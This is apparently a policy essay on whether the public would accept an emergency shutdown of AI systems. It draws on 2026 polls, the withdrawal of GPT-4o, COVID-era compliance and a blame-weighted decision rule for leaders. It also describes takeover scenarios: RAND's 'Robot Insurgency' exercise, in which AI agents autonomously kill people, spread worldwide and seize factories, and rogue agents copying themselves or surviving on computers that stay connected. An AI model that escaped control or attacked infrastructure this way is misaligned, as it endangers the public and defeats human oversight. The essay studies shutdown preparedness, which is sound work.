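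Ten days later his administration had its accord with the companies. The companies had good reasons to sign. Their leaders had just said publicly that the technology might be too dangerous to rush, and by 15 September The Express Tribune was carrying reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a standards body. A voluntary agreement was also less of a burden than a law would have been. For Trump, the Accord was a way to respond five weeks before the midterm elections without slowing anyone down. Public opinion probably mattered mainly because both sides had to be seen to respond to it. They did so only partly, since most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

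The December deadlines made the Accord more definite. Besides the auditors, the plan requires minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Officials announced the deadlines a month after the elections, when they had less to gain from pleasing voters, which suggests that the process was not driven only by electoral pressure. It is too early to know whether the companies will meet the deadlines, or what will happen if an auditor finds something alarming.

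OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was the most costly step any company took. OpenAI said it cancelled the model for safety reasons, and it may have found a serious problem in its own tests. It was also preparing to sell shares and had reason to fear a second scandal within three months of the first. Safety and fear of scandal were both reasons to cancel, so it is impossible to tell from the decision how much public alarm contributed. The cancellation did not amount to a pause, because OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

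Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Despite this similarity, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. She promised talks with the leading AI laboratories and international work on testing and early warning. After Fukushima, too, countries where opinion had moved by similar amounts made very different decisions about their reactors. In both cases, policy seems to have depended more on who was in power than on how worried people were.

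### How the three predictions fared

People who expect a visible disaster to make drastic action possible can fairly say that no such disaster happened. The break-in at Hugging Face was at best a weak warning, because it hurt nobody whom the public could see and many people never heard of it. They can also point out that politicians acted quickly once people were paying attention. Less than a month after Coxon resigned, the companies had signed an agreement with a president who opposed regulation. But the agreement was only a promise of reviews, which is far less drastic than shutting a data centre. The one drastic proposal, Sanders's ban, had made no progress by the time attention peaked. People also noticed the danger when insiders described it, which counts somewhat against the idea that a disaster would persuade the public without anyone explaining it.

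The prediction that people would dispute or forget the warnings was more accurate, though not for the reason its supporters usually give. The president disputed them, and about a quarter of Americans thought they were marketing. Most measures of opinion barely moved, but this may be because most people already agreed that AI was dangerous and so learned little from the warnings. Gwern's argument was about people who have no prior picture of the danger and accept a harmless explanation, and there were fewer such people by 2026 than when Sydney appeared. The government was also still setting deadlines in December, so the warnings were not quickly forgotten.

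A harmless incident that changed many minds, or quickly led to a costly and lasting measure, would have counted against this prediction, but neither clearly happened. Liberals became more worried between 2023 and September 2026, but the polls don't show more precisely when. The Accord has lasted so far but has cost little. Cancelling the release was costly, but OpenAI soon replaced the model.

There was little sign of overreaction. Three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but they apparently carried on with their daily lives. Public pressure did not force any government into a hasty shutdown, and the US government did less than most people wanted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most people preferred slowing AI down to stopping it.

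This is a mild test, because people who fear overreaction are thinking of a day when hospitals or banks stop working and everyone wants action. In September, nobody had to decide whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The closest thing to a hasty shutdown in 2026 was the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Officials issued it a month before OpenAI disclosed the breach and three months before the warnings that most Americans said they had followed.

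## Whether support for stopping AI survives the cost

Across four national polls in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 48% wanted to pause it, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and very few wanted a complete stop. The figures differ so much partly because the pollsters gave people different answers to choose from. None of the four questions mentioned giving up a service people already use, which many would have to do if a government shut a data centre.

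### Four polls in one month

Politico's poll, whose American results appear in The Blaze, made people choose between pausing and continuing. AP-NORC, whose poll Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, asked only about speed. CBS News and Quinnipiac let people choose something between continuing and stopping.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
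| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults, online | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce risks; or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Answers included slowing down and stopping completely | Most for slowing down, very few for a complete stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | Too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter about right |
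| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Four options for what US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Politico's question didn't offer slowing AI down, which seems to be the most popular answer, so people who wanted that had to choose a pause, choose to continue, or say they didn't know. Also, the reason given for a pause was, in Irtafax's paraphrase, that AI is already good enough, so people could choose a pause and expect to keep every AI tool they had.

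The remaining 23% of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. From the same results, a campaigner could truthfully say that 77% of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and a lobbyist that 70% did not choose to stop. Quinnipiac's option to stop was also temporary, since companies could start again once someone had evaluated the systems. That may be why 30% of people chose it, when very few chose a complete stop in the CBS News poll.

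AP-NORC's larger majority is weaker evidence of which policies people support, because those who think AI is developing too fast may want a ban, a new law, or just fewer new programs to learn at work.

Public First asked Politico's question in six countries, and support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that a majority of adults want a pause, but only Britain's figure was above half, and by less than the poll's 2.2-point margin of error. Many Europeans are neutral or undecided about AI's merits. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which they made up between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary.

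### What happens when a poll mentions China

Large majorities still favour caution in some polls that mention competition with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China".

The wording gave people a reason to go fast but did not tell them that going carefully would put the United States behind. Voters could choose caution and assume that their country would keep its lead. In a separate poll question, Politico asked people to weigh safety against the risk that other countries would gain a technological advantage. In Canada and Britain, 53% still put safety first, but Americans were split.

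Most people in the CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down, and most also said the United States must develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. But a president who had to choose could cite the poll to support either policy. The AP-NORC poll has a similar problem, because people could call as many goals important as they liked. About eight in ten said it was highly important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times.

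Competition with China would matter much more in a debate about halting AI training for a year than in one about isolating a data centre for a week. A rival could gain a good deal in a year, but the United States would lose little ground by disconnecting one network where an official had found a dangerous agent. Polls about the AI race are therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a short, narrow response.

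### An experiment in seven countries

Most pollsters ask people about one policy at a time, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between policies. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

In a conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed mainly at safety or innovation, whether they put the government or technology companies in charge, and whether they worked nationally or internationally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

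People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time compared with 44%. The other two features each made a difference of only about three points. The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in workplaces as for AI in policing and warfare. It did not depend on whether people were on the political left or right, but was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

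People in Britain, Germany and the United States preferred safety most strongly, and people in India did so more modestly. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if people had no preference). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about growth driven by technology. If so, a government that asked other countries to join a long halt in training might find the least public support in China, whose cooperation it would need most.

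A gap of 12 points is large for an experiment like this, but people still often chose a proposal that put innovation first. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, and most of the officials and executives who would have to order a shutdown belong to that group.

None of the proposals in the experiment involved shutting anything down, and none told people what they would lose by choosing safety. Most people would find it easier to give up some future innovation than to spend next week without the software their office depends on.

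### Slower progress is not much of a price

Some polls seem to include a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 77% said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower.

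But for someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast, slower development is a benefit. A better test would ask about losing something the person wants to keep, such as a job, a medical appointment or the use of a bank card. None of these polls did that. Politico's question about falling behind other countries came closest, but that is a national loss that most people would never notice in their own lives.

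Support can fall quickly when people have to pay. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans supported adding $1 a month to electricity bills to fight climate change, but 68% opposed adding $10. Many who opposed the larger fee presumably still thought climate change was serious, but did not think fighting it was worth $10 a month to them or did not believe the money would help.

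People also tend to say they would pay more than they really do. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. They found that the typical hypothetical payment was about 1.35 times the real one, though the difference was much larger in some studies. This research was about money, so the same ratio shouldn't be applied to support for a shutdown. But it is a good reason to expect that fewer people would accept a shutdown than say they would in a survey, even if the survey described the cost.

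Stated support might instead be too low, for two reasons. First, people usually answer surveys in a normal week, and they might be willing to give up much more if they had just seen a power station fail. Many people gave up a lot at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Second, people may be happy to give something up if everyone else has to.

The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, but would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave at the same time. Many of them used TikTok mainly because others did. Some people probably use AI for the same reason, such as a freelance translator who can't match competitors' prices without it. Some of them might be relieved by a shutdown that applied to everybody, even though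 their daily use would suggest that they could not bear one.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI down and banning some systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. The paper also cites research in which people with more trust in government were more willing to accept high taxes and other burdens to protect the environment. These findings are discouraging for an American shutdown, because most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Many people who want AI restricted might still not believe his administration if it asked them to accept the burdens of a shutdown.

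### Who would pay, and when

If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, a teacher who uses a chatbot to write worksheets would still have the same chatbot. The developers and their investors would lose money immediately. Other people would miss out on future benefits, such as a medicine that a better model might have helped to find. The patients who would have taken it would be unlikely to protest, because nobody could say who they were.

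By contrast, if AI services that people already use were switched off, the teacher would notice the same morning, and so would a company that had replaced its customer service staff with AI agents. The benefit would be harder to see, because if the shutdown worked, nothing terrible would happen.

There is some dispute about how many people would miss AI itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that most people find AI only modestly useful, as a cleverer form of Google search. In the Fox News poll, 48% of voters used it at least monthly and 52% used it rarely or never. Public First found that in five of the six countries it surveyed, all except Spain, at least a third of adults had rarely or never used AI. These people would lose little if a chatbot were withdrawn.

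People would probably care more about losing a data centre than a chatbot, because businesses that have nothing to do with AI also keep their systems there. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot would still notice if the pharmacy could not look up a prescription. If a poll asked about stopping AI, though, this person might think of chatbots and robots rather than the pharmacy.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, expects support for stopping AI to fall as more people use it. He told Politico that most people had heard plenty of frightening stories about AI but had not felt its benefits. The evidence so far does not support his prediction. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. Gallup cites research showing that young adults have also become more negative about AI despite adopting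 it.

But Chilson could still be right about a shutdown even if he is wrong about people's opinions. A nurse may dislike AI more every year even as she depends on it more. She would tell a pollster that AI was harmful, but might still be furious if somebody turned off the system she uses to check doses.

### The votes against data centres

Voting has consequences that answering a poll does not. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. According to Political Wire, CNBC counted 41 such measures to restrict construction, in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

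This looks at first like strong evidence that people will act against AI even when it costs them something. A town that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue and construction work. The voters had also usually heard the other side of the argument from a company that wanted to build.

But their reasons were mostly local. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* describes Quinnipiac's March survey of 1,397 adults, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Electricity costs were the most common reason, cited by 72%, followed by water use at 64%. People might oppose an aluminium smelter for much the same reasons. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition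 to data centres and fear of extinction are distinct, though both are directed at AI.

Building a data centre and shutting one down in an emergency also hurt different people. A town next to a planned data centre would get the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the people using its computers would live elsewhere. Residents who vote against it avoid both and can still use AI that runs in another state. In an emergency shutdown, the users would lose the service and the neighbours might hardly notice. Someone who voted against a new data centre could therefore still demand that the government reconnect an existing one after a shutdown.

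The votes may still affect how powerful AI becomes. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) suggests that public hostility could become a financial liability for AI companies if it keeps limiting their access to the resources they need. If enough towns refuse to provide them, companies may have to train their models more slowly, even though the voters were concerned about water. Votes that gradually restrict future AI are weak evidence of whether the same voters would let officials turn off a working system overnight.

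### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Much better evidence about the loss of a working system comes from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained online. Some missed a tool they relied on for work, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

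These users had lost very little compared with what they might lose in an emergency. ChatGPT still worked, and OpenAI considered the new model better. If so many people objected to a replacement, a government that left them with no chatbot should expect a much stronger protest. The protesters also already had some influence over the company, because they could cancel their subscriptions.

However, danger was not OpenAI's reason for withdrawing the model. The company gave users almost no warning and no reason to feel that giving up the model would help anyone. It could also easily reverse the decision. Many of the same users might have accepted the loss if OpenAI had just found the model attacking hospitals.

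OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It had announced the date about two weeks earlier and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users on the service, that could still have been several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again. But most users had moved to other models by then. An official planning a shutdown could learn that a substitute helps a great deal if people have had time to get used to it. In an emergency, people would not have months to adjust, and the obvious substitutes might be other AI systems with the same weakness.

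We can't tell from either episode what the average user thought. A few thousand angry posts can come from a tiny share of a large user base, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. In an emergency, too, the loudest complaints might come from a minority, while most people quietly put up with the shutdown.

### What people accepted during COVID-19

The Covid restrictions of 2020 are the best example of a whole population giving up, at short notice, things it valued. On 24 March 2020, the day after Boris Johnson told people in Britain to stay at home, YouGov found that 93% supported the measures and 4% opposed them. If a pollster had asked a year earlier whether the government should close every pub and school for weeks because of a virus, far fewer people would probably have agreed.

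People supported the rules, and most of those who stayed away from businesses would have done so without an order, because they were afraid of catching the virus. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to count visits to American businesses, and compared nearby places that were under different restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but the legal restrictions explained only seven of those points.

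This is encouraging for anyone who expects the public to reject an emergency response because of what people would have to give up. But staying at home in 2020 made people personally safer, and giving up an AI model would not, because an agent attacking the power grid would also affect the homes of people who had stopped using it. People would have to accept the loss for everyone's sake and trust officials who said it was necessary.

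Compliance with the most demanding rules soon weakened. In a large study by University College London, the share of people in Britain who said they were following the rules completely fell from about 70% to under 60% over two weeks in the spring of 2020. The government was starting to relax its lockdown then, so some people may have thought the danger was passing or found the new rules confusing. By January 2021, when hospitals were filling up again, compliance in the same study was at its highest since the previous April.

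This recovery suggests that people were responding to how dangerous they thought the situation was, rather than simply running out of patience. In January 2021 they could see the danger in the daily death count. A shutdown that had contained an AI system would produce no such figures. After two weeks, people would have daily evidence of the shutdown's costs but none that the danger remained, unless officials found a convincing way to show it.

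People also kept up precautions for longer when they were less of a burden. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from 14 countries and found that during 2020 people became less careful about keeping their distance from others but more likely to wear masks. Wearing a mask is a small nuisance that soon becomes a habit, while avoiding friends may get harder every week. Doing without a particular AI model might be more like wearing a mask, because people could get used to another one. Doing without a hospital's computer system would get harder as postponed operations piled up.

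Governments also paid many people to accept the restrictions. Three days before its lockdown, Britain announced that it would cover 80% of the wages of employees who could not work, up to £2,500 a month. A government could similarly compensate businesses that lost their computer systems in an AI shutdown, which might keep their owners from campaigning to end the shutdown. But money would not replace a patient's cancelled operation, and few governments could arrange the payments within a day unless they had planned them beforehand.

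The 2020 pandemic gives some support to people who expect the public to demand action, since a frightened population accepted enormous sacrifices almost at once. It gives as much support to people who expect that mood to pass, since arguments over reopening followed. The first few weeks of the pandemic are the more useful comparison for an AI emergency that officials could end in three days, and the later arguments are more useful for one that lasted for months.

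### A survey with a price

A better survey would describe a particular shutdown and ask people whether they would accept it. For example:

*Officials think there is a one-in-five chance that an AI agent has got into the national power grid. They could probably stop it by switching off the data centres where it runs for seven days. During that time, card payments would often fail where you live, and hospitals would postpone operations that are not urgent. Should they do it?*

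Researchers would randomly assign people to read different versions of the scenario. The shutdown might last a day or a month, and the chance of harm might be 1% or close to 100%. People might lose anything from a popular chatbot to a week's wages, and the government might or might not pay them back. The evidence would also vary. Some people might read that only the government was worried, others that independent experts agreed, and others that a city had already lost power.

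The important result would be how quickly support fell as each detail changed. If 80% accepted a one-day shutdown and 70% accepted a month-long one, officials would have little reason to fear public opposition. If support fell to 25% after a week, they would know they had about a week to find a narrower response. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about five percentage points would usually be too large to attribute to chance.

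The researchers should include a group that reads only the question "Should the government stop dangerous AI?" Comparing support in that group with support in the others would measure how much ordinary polls exaggerate support. The researchers should also run the survey in several countries and ask about both kinds of measure, since people might accept a year's halt in training more easily than a day without payments.

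People would still be guessing how they would behave. To reduce the guesswork, researchers could pay some of them to give up AI tools for a week, and record how much money they demanded and how many gave in early. When a popular AI service or a large data centre next breaks down for a day, researchers could also ask the people affected whether they would put up with six more days to stop a dangerous system, since those people would already know what the first day was like.

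## How expected public reaction affects decisions in an emergency

Officials in an AI emergency would have to guess how the public would react. This guess would hardly affect their decisions if they expected support for whatever they did, but officials who expected blame for a false alarm might wait for more evidence while a dangerous agent spread.

### Whether people follow their leaders in a crisis

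In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller observed that American presidents became more popular after sudden, dramatic international events, which he called the "rally round the flag" effect. If an AI attack had this effect, a president who ordered a shutdown could count on most people's support for at least the first few weeks.

Large rises in a president's approval during a crisis are rare. In *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, Morris (2026) finds only three conflicts that clearly raised a president's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) by ten points or more: the Second World War, the Gulf War and the Iraq war. The largest rise was 29 points, in the Gulf War. George W. Bush's approval rose much further after the attacks of 11 September 2001, from about 50% to 90% in Gallup's polls. An AI attack on American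 power stations would resemble those attacks more than a war abroad.

But American politics has become more divided since 2001. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports that nearly three months later, 90% of Democrats disapproved of the campaign and 73% of Republicans supported it. Only 40% of Republicans had favoured starting an attack, according to the Miami Herald. The questions may have differed, but many Republicans seem to have become supportive once their president had acted, whereas Democrats did not. Trump got no general rally in the COVID-19 pandemic either, which *Vulnerable Americans rally around a president in a crisis* (Clarke, Stewart and Whiteley) attributes to the same division. A president who ordered an AI shutdown could therefore expect support from one party and considerable suspicion from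 the other.

### What the Iraq war shows about persuasion

People often cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of officials choosing a policy first and persuading the public afterwards. Before the September 11 attacks, some members of the Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. Officials then spent more than a year warning that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and close ties to terrorists. Later investigations found no factual basis for either claim.

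Polls, however, show no overall rise in support for invading Iraq during the year in which Bush argued for it. Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023) reports that 73% of Americans already favoured military action a few weeks before he began to make his case in the January 2002 State of the Union address. In the months before the invasion, support was between 55% and 68%. Bush's campaign may have stopped support from falling further. It may also have encouraged the false belief that Saddam had helped the 2001 attackers, which 66% of Americans held in October 2002.

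In early 2002 large majorities also favoured using force against terrorist groups in Somalia and Sudan, but the United States invaded neither country. The frightened public would have accepted several policies, and the government chose the one that some officials had wanted for years. After a serious AI attack, the public might similarly accept closing data centres, halting AI training or retaliating against a foreign state. The government's choice would depend a good deal on which officials had a plan ready, whether or not the plan suited the threat.

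The support peaked at 74% in the spring of 2003 but had faded by January 2007, when Americans opposed sending more troops by 61% to 31%. Bush sent more than 20,000 anyway, and the last combat troops did not leave until December 2011.

### How the public can block a policy

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that public opinion is better at stopping policies than at starting them. Its examples are the attempted repeal of Obamacare and the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Public opposition helped to defeat both, although the repeal also failed because three Republican senators voted against their party. The essay concludes that this should favour AI safety, because people can obstruct new AI projects without agreeing on what they want instead.

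In an emergency, the public's tendency to prefer the status quo could work against safety. Shutting down the AI would be the new policy, and people who wanted their services back would be asking only for a return to normal. But public opposition usually takes months to defeat a policy, as the Iraq war showed. In the first few days, it would matter mainly if companies and users refused to cooperate, or if leaders held back because they expected opposition later.

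Some leaders may not worry much about public reaction. The political scientist Dino Christenson considers public opinion one of the most powerful modern checks on presidents who act alone, but in WashU's *How polarization limits power of public opposition* (2026) he expects public opposition to Trump's actions in Venezuela to have little influence on the president. A president who listens mainly to his own supporters might ignore most of the public, whether it wants a shutdown or wants one to end.

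People would also judge a shutdown by who was asking for it. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most of that group had none. Politicians are not trusted much more. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

Distrust could sometimes make a shutdown easier. If a company insisted that its agent was harmless, few people would believe it, and officials could overrule it with little risk of a public backlash. But if the president said that the agent was dangerous, many people would doubt that too. They might be more likely to believe a company that asked the government to shut down its own product.

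### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

RAND's exercise about a mysterious cyberattack gives some idea of whether officials would think about the public at all. Smith and colleagues ran this "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each two-hour run, the participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

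Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a great deal between groups. One consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

In the first turn, the unexplained cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and struck machines across the country, including drones and robots. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. In both turns, the players had to advise the president on how to respond.

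All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They asked for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems, and for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption.

In the first turn, two groups wanted to keep public panic from interfering with their plans. In the second, they asked how people might act against the AI on their own, and they wanted a way to track the public's mood and how dangerous people thought the situation was. They also wanted messages prepared in advance, but could not agree on what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that people would wreck equipment needed to end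 the crisis.

This disagreement over what to tell the public would be dangerous in a real emergency. If one official told people to disable any suspicious robot and another told them to leave robots alone, someone might smash a robot delivering medicine in a hospital. The fear of panic is less well founded, since people rarely flee or turn violent in disasters. How people would try to help themselves was a better question.

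Games like this can uncover questions officials would ask and plans they would find missing, which is what RAND designed this one to do. They can't show how likely officials are to order a shutdown. Four groups are too few, and the two that did not make the public a main subject may have run out of time. No player could lose an election or have a relative's operation cancelled because of a decision in the game. The players also knew the game was part of a series about advanced AI, so they had more reason than real officials to suspect AI.

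RAND could learn more about how expected public reaction affects decisions by adding a second team to play journalists, hospital managers and opposition politicians. Between turns, this team could make angry phone calls to the officials and show them contradictory polls. The researchers could then see whether the officials changed their recommendations.

### A decision rule with blame in it

A simple rule illustrates how expected blame could change a leader's decision. The numbers are invented, and all losses are in the same arbitrary units.

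- *p* is the probability that the threat is real.
- *C* is the cost of the shutdown.
- *L* is the harm from waiting if the threat is real.
- *F* is the blame the leader expects for a false alarm.
- *W* is the blame the leader expects for acting too late.

A leader who acts pays *C* whatever happens, and also *F* if the threat is not real, so the expected cost of acting is *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*. A leader who waits pays only if the threat is real, so the expected cost of waiting is *p*(*L* + *W*). Acting is better for the leader when

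*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *W* + *F*)

Suppose the shutdown would cost 10 and waiting could cause harm of 80.

| What the leader expects | *F* | *W* | Acts if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Equal blame for either mistake | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Much more blame for acting late | 5 | 40 | 12% |
| Blame only for acting late | 0 | 120 | 5% |

If blame is left out, the leader should act when the probability of a real threat is above 12.5%. A leader who fears both kinds of blame equally would wait until it reached 25%, because at 12.5% seven out of eight alarms are false, and the leader is far more likely to be blamed for a false alarm than for a delay. With these numbers, the blame for a delay (*W*) has to be seven times as large as the blame for a false alarm (*F*) for the two to cancel out.

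The rule can produce any of the three predictions. In the second row, the government waits too long because people might dismiss the threat. In the third, the public cares a great deal about delay and forgives most false alarms, and the leader acts almost as if there were no blame. In the last, the government overreacts because it fears looking careless.

Nobody knows how large *F* and *W* would be in an AI emergency. Bush's experience suggests that voters can be slow to blame a leader for a false alarm. By November 2004 American forces had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but 51% of voters still approved of the decision to go to war, and Bush won re-election. Voters might blame a leader much sooner for a needless AI shutdown, because they would notice the failed card payments that week.

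The rule leaves out several things that could matter as much as blame:

- **The shutdown might fail.** If it worked only half the time, the threshold without blame would double to 25%.
- **Waiting can bring information.** One more day might reveal who was responsible, and only part of the harm might happen in the meantime.
- **There are usually more than two options.** A leader might be able to isolate one data centre first and others later.
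- **Nobody knows *p*.** Advisers could give the leader very different estimates, and a frightening picture could matter more than any of them.
- **Blame depends on what leaders say and do.** People may forgive a false alarm if officials admitted from the start that they were unsure.

Blame also matters less as the possible harm grows. If *L* were 8,000 instead of 80, a leader who expected equal blame for either mistake would act at a probability of about 0.4%. But the leader would have to believe in a catastrophe that has never happened, and a government that followed the rule strictly might order repeated shutdowns.

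### Two shutdowns that needed no new powers

In the autumn of 2026, officials and companies took two kinds of precaution without first having to persuade the public. Both involved stopping a service quickly on incomplete evidence, though neither was a response to an AI emergency.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of this spread widely. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no injuries or collisions.

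The DMV could move quickly because Waymo needed its permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let the agency limit where a company's cars drive, how fast they go and in what weather. Waymo kept its service on city streets. The DMV said that to end the restriction, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

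The video may have made the decision easier, but the order became public only on 17 November, so the DMV was probably not trying to win public approval. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so the restriction could lead to a few more injuries if passengers switch to ordinary taxis. But the DMV faced little risk of blame for being too cautious, because nobody could trace a particular injury to its decision.

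The October shutdowns were much wider, and the operators of the affected websites made most of the decisions themselves. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found using AI. Details of the flaws had leaked early, and security agencies advised anyone who could not install the fixes in time to consider going offline.

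Many organisations took their websites offline the same day. The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) lists German government sites, numerous Dutch hospital websites and Japan's tax service among them. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* reports that 32 government services were offline in Britain. In the Netherlands, the national cyber security centre took down its own site and many organisations followed its example, much as Granovetter's firms followed one another.

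Experts still disagree about how serious the threat was. By 26 October security firms were backing away from their first warnings, as SC Media reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. About three weeks after the fixes came out, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and said some experts thought people had exaggerated the danger. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who used one of the flaws to get into a network linked to the US government. Nobody can tell how many attacks the precautions prevented.

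Most of these organisations would have lost little by being wrong. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, had its website back within a day. An AI shutdown would be harder to arrange this way because the people who switched off a data centre would disrupt everyone else who used it. Voluntary action would also be less reliable, because an AI agent could survive on the computers of the few companies that refused to disconnect, whereas taking a website offline protects it even if others stay up.

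### Preparing the decision in advance

#### Agreed triggers

Since there is no agreed threshold for an emergency response, Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write clear rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. An agreed trigger should reduce *F* in the decision rule, because a leader could point to a rule that others had accepted beforehand. It should also increase *W*, because everyone would know if the leader ignored the rule.

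The October advice to install the fixes or go offline worked much like a trigger, and it was simple enough for many organisations to follow within hours. But a trigger can be based on the wrong measure. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that the most alarming figures were for vulnerable servers and attempted attacks, which ran into the millions. Neither figure showed how many servers attackers had broken into. A trigger for an AI emergency should therefore depend on evidence such as an agent running on computers where nobody had installed it, rather than on the number of alerts.

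#### Narrow and reversible shutdowns

A narrower shutdown costs less, but its bigger advantage in the decision rule may be that it attracts less blame. Suppose a leader expects blame of 20 for either mistake. Reducing the cost of the response from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold for acting only from 25% to about 21%. If the narrower response also reduces the blame for a false alarm from 20 to 5, the threshold falls to under 10%.

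Waymo's history shows the risk of reversing a shutdown too soon. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company had already paused its freeway service voluntarily in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, before the November incidents. Reconnecting too soon would be much worse if the danger were an AI agent that could copy itself. Officials should therefore decide what evidence would justify reconnecting a system, and have someone other than its developer check that evidence.

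#### Legal authority and its abuse
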